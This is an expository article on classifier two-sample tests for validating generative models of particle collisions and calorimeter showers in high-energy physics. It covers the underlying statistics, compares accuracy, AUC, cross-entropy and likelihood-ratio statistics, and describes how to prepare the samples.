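# Classifier two-sample tests for generative models in high-energy physics

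## Simulated collisions, generative models and the two-sample question

A classifier two-sample test checks whether two sets of data come from the same probability distribution. In high-energy physics, the two sets are usually simulated particle collisions. One comes from a detailed simulation that physicists trust but that runs slowly, and the other comes from a generative model, a neural network that imitates the detailed simulation and runs much faster. An analyst trains a program called a classifier to tell which set each example came from. If it classifies new examples better than chance would explain, the generative model's distribution differs from the detailed simulation's. Physicists also use such tests to compare simulation with recorded data.

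### From the collision to the detector signal

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN collides protons, and experiments such as ATLAS and CMS record what comes out. Theoretical predictions concern quarks and gluons, the constituents of the proton, while detectors produce electrical signals. A chain of Monte Carlo programs connects the predictions to the signals. These programs draw random numbers to choose among the possible outcomes of each process, so every run yields a different simulated collision.

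Simulating a collision starts with an event generator. *Monte Carlo Event Generators* (Reuter, 2025) divides the generator's work into stages. In the hard scattering, two proton constituents collide at high energy. The outgoing quarks and gluons radiate up to a hundred more in a parton shower. Hadronization then binds these into composite particles such as pions, and the unstable ones decay. An energetic quark or gluon therefore reaches the detector as a narrow spray of particles called a jet.

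Geant4, the standard toolkit for detector simulation at the LHC, then moves each particle through a model of the detector in small steps. At each step it calculates how far the particle travels before it interacts or enters another piece of material, draws the outcome at random, records the energy deposited and adds any new particles to the list to be simulated. Digitisation converts the energy deposits into simulated electronic signals. Finally, the same software that the experiments use on real data reconstructs particles and jets from these signals.

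Much of the computing time goes to the calorimeter, the dense part of the detector that stops particles to measure their energy. An electron entering it emits photons, the photons turn into pairs of electrons and positrons, and these emit more photons, until many particles share the original energy. This cascade is called a calorimeter shower, or simply a shower, and Geant4 has to track its particles one by one. *Inductive Simulation of Calorimeter Showers with Normalizing Flows* (2023) reports that an electron shower in two widely used benchmark datasets takes roughly 100 seconds on average, and much longer at the highest energies. *Point-cloud generative models for fast calorimeter simulation across particles and geometries* (Buss, Day-Hall and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full event takes between about 100 and 10,000 seconds of processor time.

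Those seconds add up to a large share of the experiments' computing time. Novák, Hahnfeld and Morgan (2026) report in *G4HepEm* that detector simulation took about 38% of all the processor hours ATLAS used before the LHC's third run, more than event generation, reconstruction and analysis together. At LHCb, a smaller experiment, simulation as a whole takes around 90% of the processing power available outside data-taking, and the calorimeter accounts for about half of the Geant4 time, according to *Computing and software for LHCb Upgrade II* (2025). Novák and colleagues say experiments usually need two or three simulated events for every recorded one, while Buss and colleagues estimate about ten. Demand will grow, because the upgraded High-Luminosity LHC should deliver roughly ten times the data of the first three runs. Better code gives only limited savings. Novák and colleagues rewrote the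 tracking of electrons, positrons and photons, which can take 60–80% of simulation time, and cut the time for events with top quarks by 14–21%, depending on the detector.

### What a generative model replaces

A generative model turns random numbers, usually Gaussian noise, into examples that resemble its training sample. To replace Geant4 in simulating the calorimeter, developers train such a model on Geant4 showers. The trained model takes the energy of the incoming particle, and sometimes its type and direction, and produces the energy deposits without tracking the cascade. Buss and colleagues report that CaloClouds3, a model for photon showers, runs on average about 120 times faster than Geant4 on a single processor. *CaloChallenge 2022* (Krause, Faucci Giannelli and colleagues, 2024) reports that ATLAS has already produced several billion events with another such model, FastCaloGAN.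 *Machine learning in LHCb Simulation* (2025) describes a similar model at LHCb that is ready for production.

The calorimeter is the most established target for generative models, but Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026), in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, list attempts at every stage of the simulation. Some models generate the hard scattering, and others generate the hadronization. There are also models that produce the particles of a finished jet, or even the reconstructed event, without simulating the intermediate steps.

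Several designs compete:

- A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network that tries to spot its output.
- A variational autoencoder compresses examples into a simple code and learns to decode random codes.
- A normalizing flow is an invertible transformation of noise, so it also gives the probability density of whatever it generates.
- A diffusion model removes noise from a random starting point in many small steps. Flow matching, a close relative, learns a smooth path from noise to data.
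- An autoregressive model generates one component at a time, each conditional on those before it.

GANs tend to leave out whole regions of the data, and flows blur sharp edges. Diefenbacher and colleagues rate diffusion and flow matching as the current best for quality, though slower at generating samples.

### Showers, jets and events as data

To a statistician, each of these objects is a list of numbers. The simplest list for a shower gives the energy in each voxel, a small volume of the calorimeter. The CaloChallenge, a community competition that began in 2022 and drew 31 submissions, used four datasets of this form. The alternative is a point cloud, a list of individual energy deposits and their positions that varies in length from shower to shower.

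Jets can also be represented as point clouds. The benchmark is JetNet, which Kansal, Duarte and colleagues released with *Particle Cloud Generation with Message Passing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021). It describes each particle in a jet by two angles relative to the jet's axis and by the particle's share of the jet's transverse momentum (the momentum at right angles to the beam). The original version keeps the 30 particles with the most transverse momentum and pads shorter lists with zeros. A later version, which *DeepTreeGANv2* (2023) uses, keeps up to 150.

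An event is everything that comes out of one collision. At the level of the hard scattering, it has few dimensions. The *n* outgoing particles have 3*n* momentum components, conservation of energy and momentum removes four, and the unknown energies of the two colliding constituents add two, which gives 3*n* − 2 dimensions.

| Object | Representation | Numbers per example |
|---|---|---|
| Photon shower, ATLAS calorimeter | Energy per voxel | 368 |
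| Charged-pion shower, ATLAS calorimeter | Energy per voxel | 533 |
| Electron shower, idealised calorimeter | 45 layers × 9 rings × 16 sectors | 6,480 |
| The same showers, finer voxels | 45 layers × 18 rings × 50 sectors | 40,500 |
| Jet, up to 30 particles | 3 numbers per particle | 90 |
| Jet, up to 150 particles | 3 numbers per particle | 450 |
| Event with 2 outgoing particles | Hard-scattering variables | 4 |
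| Event with 10 outgoing particles | Hard-scattering variables | 28 |

Physicists call raw quantities such as voxel energies low-level features. They compute a few summaries from these, called high-level features, such as the mass of a jet or the width of a shower. The statistics of testing are the same for all these objects, and "event" often means one example of any of them.

### Samples without densities

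The reference events, those from the trusted source, have probability density *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*), and the generated events have density *p*<sub>gen</sub>(*x*). An analyst with formulas for both could check the generator by comparing them directly, but Geant4 provides no formula for its density. The probability of a particular shower is a sum over every sequence of interactions that could have led to it, which nobody can compute. A normalizing flow does give its own density, but the comparison also requires the reference density. An analyst normally has two finite samples, and deciding from them alone whether the densities are equal is the two-sample problem.

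*Refereeing the Referees* (Grossi, Letizia and Torre, 2024) sets out the standard framework. The null hypothesis, *H*<sub>0</sub>, is that *p*<sub>ref</sub> = *p*<sub>gen</sub>. The analyst chooses a test statistic *t*, a single number computed from the two samples that tends to be larger when they differ. The analyst then finds the null distribution, which is the distribution of *t* when *H*<sub>0</sub> is true. The p-value is the probability, under *H*<sub>0</sub>, of a *t* at least as large as the one observed. Physicists often convert it into a significance *Z*, the number of standard deviations above the mean of a normal distribution beyond which the remaining probability equals the p-value. For example, *Z* = 2 corresponds to *p* ≈ 0.023, and *Z* = 5 to about 3 in 10 million.

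A test can reject a perfect generator (a type I error, or false alarm) or pass a faulty one (a type II error). The analyst fixes the false-alarm rate α in advance, often at 5%. The test's power against a given defect is the probability of rejecting *H*<sub>0</sub> when the generator has that defect, which equals one minus the type II error rate.

Suppose that exactly 10% of showers in a very large reference sample leak energy out of the back of the calorimeter, and an analyst tests for excess leakage by counting the leaking showers among 10,000 generated ones. A perfect generator gives 1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 30. Rejecting the generator at 1,050 or more keeps the false-alarm rate at about 5%. A count of 1,075 has a p-value of about 0.007, or *Z* ≈ 2.5, so the generator fails. If the generator's true rate is 10.5%, its average count is 1,050, and the test rejects it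 only about half the time, which is a power of 50%. At a true rate of 11%, the power rises to about 95%. A pass therefore means little unless one knows which defects the test had the power to detect. Because this test uses a single number per shower, it cannot detect any defect that leaves the leakage rate unchanged.

### What histograms miss

The traditional check in particle physics is to compare the two samples using histograms of one quantity at a time. These plots are easy to read and catch many faults, but they do not catch wrong correlations. *Evaluating generative models in high energy physics* (Kansal, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two variables, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.25 between them. If a faulty generator sets the correlation to zero, each variable's distribution stays the same, so the histograms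 cannot reveal the fault however many events one collects. The joint distribution does change, with both variables positive in 29% of true events but only 25% of generated ones. If the variables were the energies in two neighbouring calorimeter layers, the spread of their sum would be too small, and the energy resolution that a physicist infers from it might be too.

A two-dimensional histogram would expose this fault, but the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten bins per variable make 100 bins for two variables and 100,000 for five. The CaloChallenge's evaluation file for photons holds 121,000 showers, so a five-variable histogram would average about one shower per bin, and each shower has 368 variables, one per voxel. Plotting every pair of voxels would take 67,528 plots and would still miss a pattern that appears only when three voxels are examined together.

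The choice of bins matters even in one dimension. *A new class of binning-free, multivariate goodness-of-fit tests* (2013) describes a case where a standard rule for the number of bins put a narrow distortion inside a single bin for samples of 50 events. For samples of 100, the same rule split the distortion between two bins, and the test lost power.

### Tests that use no classifier

Statisticians have several ways to compare samples without bins.

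- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes one variable, computes for each sample the fraction of events below every possible value, and uses the largest gap between the two fractions. Averaging it over many variables gives a test for high-dimensional data, but one that Grossi and colleagues do not expect to respond directly to correlations.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both samples onto many random directions. Along each it measures how far, on average, the points of one sample would have to move to match the other, and it then averages over directions.
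- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) relies on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two events are. It adds the average similarity within each sample and subtracts twice the average similarity between the samples. What it can detect depends on the kernel: the fourth-order polynomial that physicists often use cannot separate distributions whose averages, spreads and other moments agree up to fourth order.
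- The Fréchet distance fits a multivariate Gaussian to each sample and compares the means and covariances, so it misses any difference in shape that leaves those unchanged.

Kansal and colleagues adapted the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and the Fréchet distance to high-level physics features, as the kernel physics distance (KPD) and the Fréchet physics distance (FPD). Both names recur in the literature on generators. In Kansal and colleagues' example, MMD and the Fréchet distance both detected the missing correlation.

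### Classifiers and the likelihood ratio

A binary classifier is a function *C*(*x*) that maps an event *x* to a number between 0 and 1. Training on labelled examples adjusts the function so that reference events tend to score high and generated events low. If the training sample contains equal numbers of each, *C*(*x*) estimates the probability that *x* is a reference event.

A threshold turns scores into decisions: every event scoring above it is labeled "reference". The true positive rate is the fraction of reference events that get this label, and the false positive rate is the fraction of generated events that get it. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from 1 down to 0. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a random reference event scores higher than a random generated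 one. For example, if the reference scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and the generated scores are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the reference event scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation.

The best possible score is the likelihood ratio *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*)/*p*<sub>gen</sub>(*x*), or any increasing function of it. In the two-variable example, the ratio is 1.26 at the point (1, 1) and 0.74 at (1, −1), because the faulty generator makes too few events where the variables agree in sign and too many where they disagree. The separate histograms do not show this. For a whole sample of independent events, the likelihood ratio is the product of the ratios of the individual events.

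The likelihood ratio matters because of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard part of statistics courses for particle physicists such as the lectures of Cowan (2025). Among all tests with a given false-alarm rate, the most powerful test against a specified alternative rejects the null hypothesis when the data are sufficiently more probable under the alternative than under the null. This guarantee covers one fully specified alternative at a time, but nobody who tests a generator knows beforehand what is wrong with it. Friedman, in *On Multivariate Goodness–of–Fit and Two–Sample Testing*, describes the ideal as a test with power against all alternatives, while Kansal and colleagues point out that no single test is best against every one of them. The lemma also assumes that both densities are known. For showers and jets they are not, so the ratio has to be estimated from the samples, which a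 trained classifier can do.

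## How a trained classifier becomes a test, and which number to compute

In 2003 the Stanford statistician Jerome Friedman showed particle physicists how to turn a classifier into a two-sample test. The occasion was PHYSTAT, a conference on statistical problems in particle physics, astrophysics and cosmology. Good tests for a single variable already existed, but their extensions to many variables lose power rapidly. Friedman's solution was to have a classifier reduce each event to one score, and then to apply an existing test to the scores:

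1. Pool the *N* reference events and the *M* generated events.
2. Label each reference event +1 and each generated event −1.
3. Train a classifier on the labelled events.
4. Use it to score the events, which gives one set of scores for each sample.
5. Compare the two sets with a one-dimensional two-sample test. Its statistic becomes the statistic for the whole problem.

The analyst can choose both the classifier and the one-dimensional test. Friedman lists the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the chi-squared test (which compares histogram counts), the Mann–Whitney test (ranks), and the *t*-test (averages). The published tables for these tests give a valid p-value if the scored events were not used to train the classifier. Otherwise, the analyst needs a permutation test.

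With unlimited data, the procedure rejects every faulty generator if the classifier can approximate any function and the one-dimensional test can detect any difference between the scores. With finite data, the choice of classifier matters a lot. Friedman recommends decision trees when the samples differ in only a few variables, and nearest-neighbour or kernel methods when they differ in many. He expected the choice of one-dimensional test to matter much less, but later comparisons have only partly confirmed this.

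Thirteen years later, Weisser and Williams (2016) wrote in *Machine learning and multivariate goodness of fit* that most particle physicists still seemed unaware of the idea. They tried it on toy problems with 10,000 events per sample, training on 8,000, scoring the other 2,000, and rotating until every event had a score. In one problem, every variable was Gaussian, with a width of 1 in one sample and 0.95 in the other. The classifier tests beat a multidimensional chi-squared test with more than two variables. Neural networks and support vector machines did best on this problem, while boosted decision trees, which combine many sequences of simple cuts, did far better on a second problem with an oscillating density.

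Their third problem was a search for a particle that decays into two lighter ones, using the eight energy and momentum components of the decay products. An ordinary chi-squared test on the pair's invariant mass alone outperformed every classifier trained on the eight components. A physicist who already knows which variable shows the difference may therefore do better without a classifier. Weisser and Williams also warn that some classifiers give many events the same score, whereas standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov software often assumes no ties.

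### Accuracy on held-out events

The best-known version of the test comes from Lopez-Paz and Oquab's *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016). They label two samples of equal size, shuffle them together, split them at random into a training set and a test set, and train the classifier on the training set. The statistic is the classifier's accuracy on the test set, which is the fraction of events for which *C*(*x*) falls on the correct side of ½.

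If the generator is perfect, an event carries no information about its label, so each prediction is right with probability ½. Under this null hypothesis, the number of correct predictions among *n* test events follows a binomial distribution. For large *n* the accuracy is approximately normal, with mean ½ and standard deviation 1/(2√*n*). With 20,000 test events the standard deviation is 0.0035, so an accuracy of 0.51 is almost three standard deviations above chance.

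An accuracy this close to ½ can still be evidence against the generator. Useful tests often have poor accuracy, and the strength of the evidence depends on how rarely a perfect generator would give an accuracy at least this far above ½. Grosso, Letizia and colleagues (2023), in *Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing*, warn against treating accuracy as if it were a p-value.

At the other extreme, accuracy saturates. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested GANs that generate images of bedrooms and faces, their classifiers separated real from generated pixels almost perfectly, however good the images looked, because the generated images contained faint checkerboard patterns. Every GAN failed the test, and the accuracies were all too close to 1 to rank them. To rank the GANs, they replaced the pixels with features from a network trained on natural photographs.

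Accuracy also needs a correction when the samples have different sizes. Suppose 90% of the pooled events are reference events. The best classifier then gives *C* > ½ to every event except those at least nine times as probable under the generator as under the reference. It labels nearly every event "reference" and is right 90% of the time, even if the generator has a moderate fault. In *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing*, Hediger, Michel and Näf (2019) prove that a test built on this classifier misses some differences however much data it gets, and that changing the cut-off fixes this. With a cut-off of 0.9, the classifier labels an event "reference" exactly when the reference density exceeds the generator density. The analyst then averages the error rates of the two samples, so chance performance is again ½.

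### Why one score per event is enough

Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(probability given to the correct label), with natural logarithms. For samples of equal size, its expected value is

*L*(*C*) = −½ ∫ [*p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*) log *C*(*x*) + *p*<sub>gen</sub>(*x*) log(1 − *C*(*x*))] d*x*.

A sufficiently flexible classifier can take any value at any point, so one can minimise the integrand separately at each *x*. *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses this argument and credits it to the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues that introduced GANs. Write *a* and *b* for the reference and generated densities at a given point, and *c* for the classifier's output there. The derivative of −*a* log *c* − *b* log(1 − *c*) is −*a*/*c* + *b*/(1 − *c*), which is zero only at *c* = *a*/(*a* + *b*).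 The second derivative is positive, so this is the minimum. The best classifier is therefore

*C*(*x*) = *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*) / (*p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*) + *p*<sub>gen</sub>(*x*)) = *r*(*x*) / (1 + *r*(*x*)),

where *r* = *p*<sub>ref</sub>/*p*<sub>gen</sub> is the likelihood ratio. As *r* rises, *C* rises with it. In the earlier example of the missing correlation, the ratio of 1.26 at the point (1, 1) corresponds to a score of 0.56, and the ratio of 0.74 at (1, −1) to a score of 0.43.

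Solving for the ratio gives *r* = *C*/(1 − *C*), the classifier weight. Particle physicists call this step the likelihood ratio trick and use it for much more than testing generators. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), for instance, uses it to reweight simulated ATLAS events. Training on the mean squared error instead of cross-entropy leads to the same best classifier, as *Neural Quasiprobabilistic Likelihood Ratio Estimation with Negatively Weighted Data* (2024) points out. For samples of unequal size, *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (Cai, Goggin and Jiang, 2019) obtains the ratio from Bayes' theorem. If a fraction π of the pooled events are reference events, then *r* = [(1 − π)/π] × *C*/(1 − *C*).

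The ideal score reduces a shower with 368 voxels to a single number but keeps all the information that helps to tell the samples apart. All showers with the same score have the same value of *r*, so among them the reference density is a constant multiple of the generated density. The two sources therefore produce these showers in the same relative proportions, and further detail about a shower gives no further clue to its origin. The distribution of scores also differs between the two sources whenever the densities differ, because the average of *r* is 1 over generated events but ∫ *p*<sub>ref</sub>²/*p*<sub>gen</sub> d*x* over reference events, which exceeds 1 unless the two densities are equal.

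A real classifier learns from a finite sample, so its score only approximates the likelihood ratio. *A method for approximating optimal statistical significances with machine-learned likelihoods* (2022) notes that the score may lose relevant information, which reduces the test's power. A faulty generator is then more likely to pass. A poor classifier does not raise the false-alarm rate on held-out events, because under the null hypothesis any fixed function of the events has the same distribution in both samples. *Conformal C2ST* (2025) proposes a statistic that is less affected by a weak classifier.

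### What each statistic keeps and discards

Accuracy depends only on which side of the cut-off each score falls, so a score of 0.501 counts as much as a score of 0.999. Lopez-Paz and Oquab acknowledge that such all-or-nothing counts can have high variance, and note that their argument extends to statistics based on the scores' actual values.

The AUC uses the order of the scores. The Mann–Whitney statistic, *U*, is the number of pairs of one reference and one generated event in which the reference event scores higher. Dividing *U* by the total number of pairs, *NM*, gives the AUC. Sorting the pooled scores gives *U* without checking every pair. If *R* is the sum of the reference events' ranks in the sorted list, then *U* = *R* − *N*(*N* + 1)/2. In the earlier example with six scores, the reference events have ranks 3, 4 and 6, so *R* = 13 and *U* = 13 − 6 = 7, which matches the earlier count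 of pairs. Under the null hypothesis, the AUC of held-out events has mean ½ and standard deviation √[(*N* + *M* + 1)/(12*NM*)] if there are no ties.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if the classifier is systematically overconfident. But it also discards the size of the differences between scores, so an event with a likelihood ratio of 100 adds no more than one with a ratio of 2 if both outrank the same generated events.

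Applying the Mann–Whitney test to scores also removes a weakness it has on raw variables. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared a Gaussian with a heavier-tailed Student's *t*-distribution of the same mean and variance. The Mann–Whitney test on the variable itself did worst of the tests they tried, because the average ranks of the two samples coincide. An ideal classifier gives high scores wherever reference events are overrepresented, whether in the centre or in the tails, so the average ranks of its scores differ between the samples.

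The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for classifier scores is the largest difference between the true and false positive rates over all thresholds. If the classifier ranks events correctly, this difference equals twice the best achievable accuracy, minus one. The statistic does not require a threshold fixed in advance, but it does not account for how the scores are distributed on either side of the threshold where the difference is largest.

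Held-out cross-entropy uses the predicted probabilities themselves. Substituting the best classifier into the formula for *L* gives

*L* = log 2 − JS(*p*<sub>ref</sub>, *p*<sub>gen</sub>).

Here JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, one from each density to their equal mixture. It is 0 when the densities are equal and log 2 ≈ 0.693 when they do not overlap. Any other classifier has a larger expected cross-entropy, so log 2 minus the held-out value estimates a lower bound on the divergence. However, cross-entropy depends on probability calibration, so an overconfident classifier can rank events well and still have a cross-entropy above log 2.

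The summed log likelihood ratio is the sum of log[*C*/(1 − *C*)] over the reference events. Like cross-entropy, it uses the scores' values, but one event's contribution has no upper limit. Cai and colleagues prove that no test is more powerful if *C* is the exact class probability, a form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. They also show that the average per event tends to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two densities. One can also sum log[(1 − *C*)/*C*] over the generated events. The first sum rises sharply when the generator leaves out part of the reference distribution, and the second when it produces events that are very rare in the reference.

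The drawback of this sensitivity is that the result depends on the most extreme scores, which are the hardest to estimate. A random forest, a classifier that averages the votes of many decision trees, can return a score of exactly 0 or 1, and the logarithm is then infinite.

### A worked example

Suppose that each event is a single number. Reference events follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and a faulty generator shifts the mean to −0.05. The analyst has 10,000 events from each source and already knows the best classifier, so none of them has to go into training. The log likelihood ratio is

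log *r*(*x*) = ½(*x* + 0.05)² − ½*x*² = 0.05(*x* + 0.025),

and the score is *C*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−0.05(*x* + 0.025)</sup>). Even at *x* = 3, three standard deviations above the reference mean, the score is only 0.54. No single event reveals much about its origin.

The score exceeds ½ when *x* > −0.025, halfway between the two means. A reference event lies above this point with probability Φ(0.025), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution, and a generated event lies below it with the same probability. The expected accuracy is therefore Φ(0.025) ≈ 0.510. With 20,000 events, the standard deviation of the accuracy under the null hypothesis is 0.0035, so the excess over ½ is 2.8 standard deviations.

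The AUC is the probability that a random reference event has a larger value than a random generated event. The difference between the two values is Gaussian with mean 0.05 and variance 2, so the AUC is Φ(0.05/√2) ≈ 0.514. Its standard deviation is √[20,001/(12 × 10<sup>8</sup>)] ≈ 0.0041, so the excess over 0.5 is 3.5 standard deviations.

A statistician who knew that only the mean could be wrong would compare the sample means directly. Their difference has a standard deviation of √(2/10,000) ≈ 0.0141, so a shift of 0.05 is again 3.5 standard deviations. The difference between the two samples' average log likelihood ratios is 0.05 times the difference between their means, so the two tests are equivalent.

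| Statistic | Expected value, perfect generator | Expected value, shifted generator | Standard deviation | Separation in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.0035 | 2.8 |
| AUC | 0.500 | 0.514 | 0.0041 | 3.5 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.69346 | 0.69283 | 0.00018 | 3.5 |
| Difference in average log likelihood ratio | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0007 | 3.5 |
| Difference in means | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0141 | 3.5 |

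For a perfect generator, the cross-entropy is slightly above log 2 = 0.69315 because this fixed classifier predicts a difference that does not exist. An analyst who used log 2 as the null expectation would measure only half of the separation. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is not in the table because its null distribution is not Gaussian. The true gap between the cumulative distributions is 0.020. An observed gap of that size would have a p-value of about 0.04, although noise tends to make the observed gap somewhat larger.

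The separations of 2.8 for accuracy and 3.5 for the comparison of means correspond to p-values of about 0.0024 and 0.0002. Accuracy would need 57% more events to match the comparison of means, while the AUC would need only 5% more. Accuracy is less sensitive because it gives an event at *x* = 3, where the likelihood ratio is 1.16, the same weight as an event at *x* = 0, where it is 1.001. These figures are expectations, and the result of an actual test would scatter around them by about one standard deviation. If the analyst had to use half of the events for training and still obtained the best classifier, the separations would fall to 2.0 for accuracy and 2.5 for the comparison of means.

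### When the choice matters most

The shifted Gaussian spreads a small defect over all the events, which is a relatively favourable case for accuracy. One benchmark of Grosso and colleagues concentrates the defect instead. The reference is a falling exponential with 2,000 expected events, and the sample under test has on average ten extra events in a narrow peak far out in the tail, where the exponential predicts about two. A test designed for this peak would typically reach 4.7 standard deviations, but the accuracy test had no power. Over most of the range the classifier does no better than chance, and the number of correct guesses among 2,000 events fluctuates by about 22, which is more than ten extra events could add.

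The log likelihood ratio weights the same events very differently. At the centre of the peak, the density is about 8.5 times the reference density, so an event there adds log 8.5 ≈ 2.1 to the sum over the tested sample, while events elsewhere add almost nothing. Grosso and colleagues also applied several statistics to the same trained models from the New Physics Learning Machine (NPLM), a test built on an estimated likelihood ratio. Accuracy and AUC failed badly whenever the defect consisted of a small fraction of the events, even when accuracy was computed with the best threshold for the data at hand. Kolmogorov–Smirnov and similar tests on the scores sometimes matched the likelihood ratio, but none did on every benchmark. Chi-squared results depended on the number of bins, with narrow bins better for localised defects and wide bins better for broad ones.

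The one exception was data from a muon detector, on which accuracy and AUC outperformed the likelihood ratio. Grosso and colleagues do not fully understand why, but they suspect that the sample, which was much smaller, did not allow a good estimate of the ratio.

In *Model-Independent Detection of New Physics Signals Using Interpretable Semi-Supervised Classifier Tests*, Chakravarti, Kuusela and colleagues (2021) found much smaller differences. They mixed simulated Higgs boson events into a sample of ordinary collisions and trained a random forest to distinguish the mixture from ordinary collisions alone. Each test used 20,000 held-out events from each sample and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The table gives the percentage of 50 repetitions in which each statistic detected the Higgs events. The error rate is one minus the accuracy.

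| Higgs events in the mixture | Log likelihood ratio | AUC | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98 | 98 | 96 |
| 7% | 72 | 68 | 52 |
| 5% | 38 | 32 | 30 |
| 3% | 16 | 20 | 14 |

With only 50 repetitions, each percentage is uncertain by up to 7 points, so the likelihood ratio and the AUC are indistinguishable here. The error rate does noticeably worse only at 7%.

The ranking reversed when Chakravarti and colleagues scored the events they had trained on and retrained the forest for every permutation. At 7%, the AUC detected the Higgs events in 94% of repetitions and the error rate in 86%, but the likelihood ratio detected them in none. The forest had overfitted, and taking the logarithm of its overconfident probabilities introduced a large bias. Grosso and colleagues also computed the likelihood ratio on training events, but it was their best statistic. They had limited the flexibility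 of their models beforehand so that the models did not overfit samples drawn from the reference.

Cai and colleagues report that the average log likelihood ratio outperformed accuracy for Gaussian samples with 100 variables and only 100 events each. Part of that advantage may come from their accuracy test's two-fold cross-validation, which trains each classifier on only half of the events.

For a defect that affects many events slightly, the AUC on held-out events loses little power and does not require calibrated probabilities. The log likelihood ratio is the better choice when the defect may lie in a rare region of the data, such as the tail of an energy distribution, provided that the classifier's extreme scores are trustworthy. The analyst has to choose the statistic before looking at the results, because computing all five and reporting the most significant would push the false-alarm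 rate above the stated α.

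## Preparing the samples and training the classifier

A held-out score above chance shows that two files of events differ, but the difference may come from how the analyst stored the files or from their mixtures of incident energies, rather than from the generator. A badly trained classifier can also score at chance when the files do differ. Careful preparation rules out these other explanations.

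### Dividing the events

An analyst needs separate reference events for four purposes: training the generator, training the classifier, choosing when to stop the classifier's training, and computing the final score. Generated events are easy to produce, so the supply of reference events is usually the limiting factor.

Diefenbacher and colleagues assume that the reference events were not used to train the generator. If a generator has memorised its training showers and returns random copies of them, comparing the copies with those same showers gives an AUC of about 0.5, even though the generator cannot produce new showers. The AUC rises when fresh Geant4 showers are the reference, because a flexible classifier can learn to recognise the copies, which recur in the generated sample. In *How to Understand Limitations of Generative Networks*, Das, Favaro and colleagues (2023) plot classifier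 weights for the same Geant4 showers that trained their generator, so those plots could miss memorisation.

The CaloChallenge used separate Geant4 files for training and evaluating the generative models. Krause and colleagues divided the photon showers in the evaluation file into 80,000 for training the classifier, 20,000 for choosing its final state and 21,000 for computing the AUC. They divided each generated sample in the same way before merging it with the Geant4 showers, so every part had equal numbers from both sources.

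Classifier training passes through the data many times, and the analyst can save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, after each pass. If the analyst uses the same events to choose the best checkpoint and to compute the final score, the score comes out too high. With 1,000 held-out events per sample, the AUC for a perfect generator has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.013. The highest AUC among ten independent checkpoints would average 0.52, which looks like a small defect in the generator. Real checkpoints resemble one another, so the bias is smaller in practice, but it still makes the generator look worse than it is.

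Results also vary with the random numbers that initialise the network. Krause and colleagues trained ten classifiers for each generator and averaged their AUCs. For pairs of nearly identical jet samples, Das and colleagues trained five classifiers, kept the five best checkpoints of each, and combined all 25 outputs. They then repeated the whole procedure to confirm that the result was stable.

### Removing differences of format

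A classifier uses any difference that helps to separate the samples, even one with no physical meaning. For example, the simulated readout in the CaloChallenge's electron datasets records nothing below 15.15 keV, but a neural network can easily put 1 keV into a voxel that should be empty. One such voxel is enough to identify a shower as generated. Krause and colleagues therefore applied the same threshold to the Geant4 showers and to every submission. They also checked the submitted files for invalid entries and stored them all at the same numerical precision.

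Rounding causes the same problem when a generator works with tokens, which are entries in a finite list of allowed values. The models in *Prompting Particle Physics* (Kakati, Murnane and colleagues, 2026) divide each position coordinate into 1,024 bins. Geant4 positions are not restricted to these bins, so a classifier could recognise the generated objects by their rounding alone. The solution is to round the reference events too. *OmniJet-α* (2024), a token-based model for jets, compares 48,000 generated jets with as many reference jets that have been through the same conversion to tokens and back. The AUC is 0.54 for a model trained on two types of jet and 0.57 for models trained on one type. This comparison does not measure any damage from the rounding itself, which needs a separate check.

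Lists of particles bring two more difficulties. Networks with a fixed input size need padding, and if one file pads with zeros and the other with small non-zero numbers, the network can separate the samples by their padding alone. A mask, which marks the padded entries so that the network ignores them, prevents this. The second difficulty is order. Kakati and colleagues' models produce particles in order of decreasing transverse momentum. If the reference file uses a different order, a network that reads the list from top to bottom can separate the samples without using any physics. The analyst can sort both files the same way or use a network that is insensitive to order.

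These faults tend to give an AUC near 1 after very little training, even when the physics histograms agree. The analyst can often find the cause by training a decision tree with a single cut on simple quantities, such as the smallest non-zero energy in each event. An AUC near 1 can also reflect a real defect, so the analyst should correct only those differences that would disappear when physicists use the generator, such as those removed by a threshold that the experiment's software applies anyway.

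Scaling can cause the opposite error and let a faulty generator pass. Most networks train better when each feature is scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the analyst computes the scaling constants separately for each sample, the scaling erases any shift or change of width that the generator introduced. Both samples need the same constants. Sadek, Mikuni and Ploskon (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Point-Cloud Generation of Heavy-Ion Events*, computed theirs from the classifier's training events alone, so that the scoring events did not influence them.

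### Choosing the features

Low-level features contain all the available information, but much of it is hard to extract from a limited number of events. High-level features are easier to learn from, but a classifier given only these cannot find a defect that leaves them unchanged. Krause and colleagues ran the test on both kinds of features with the same dense network. For the photon showers of one generator, CaloScore, the AUC was 0.751 on voxel energies and 0.552 on high-level features, so the test on high-level features missed most of the defect.

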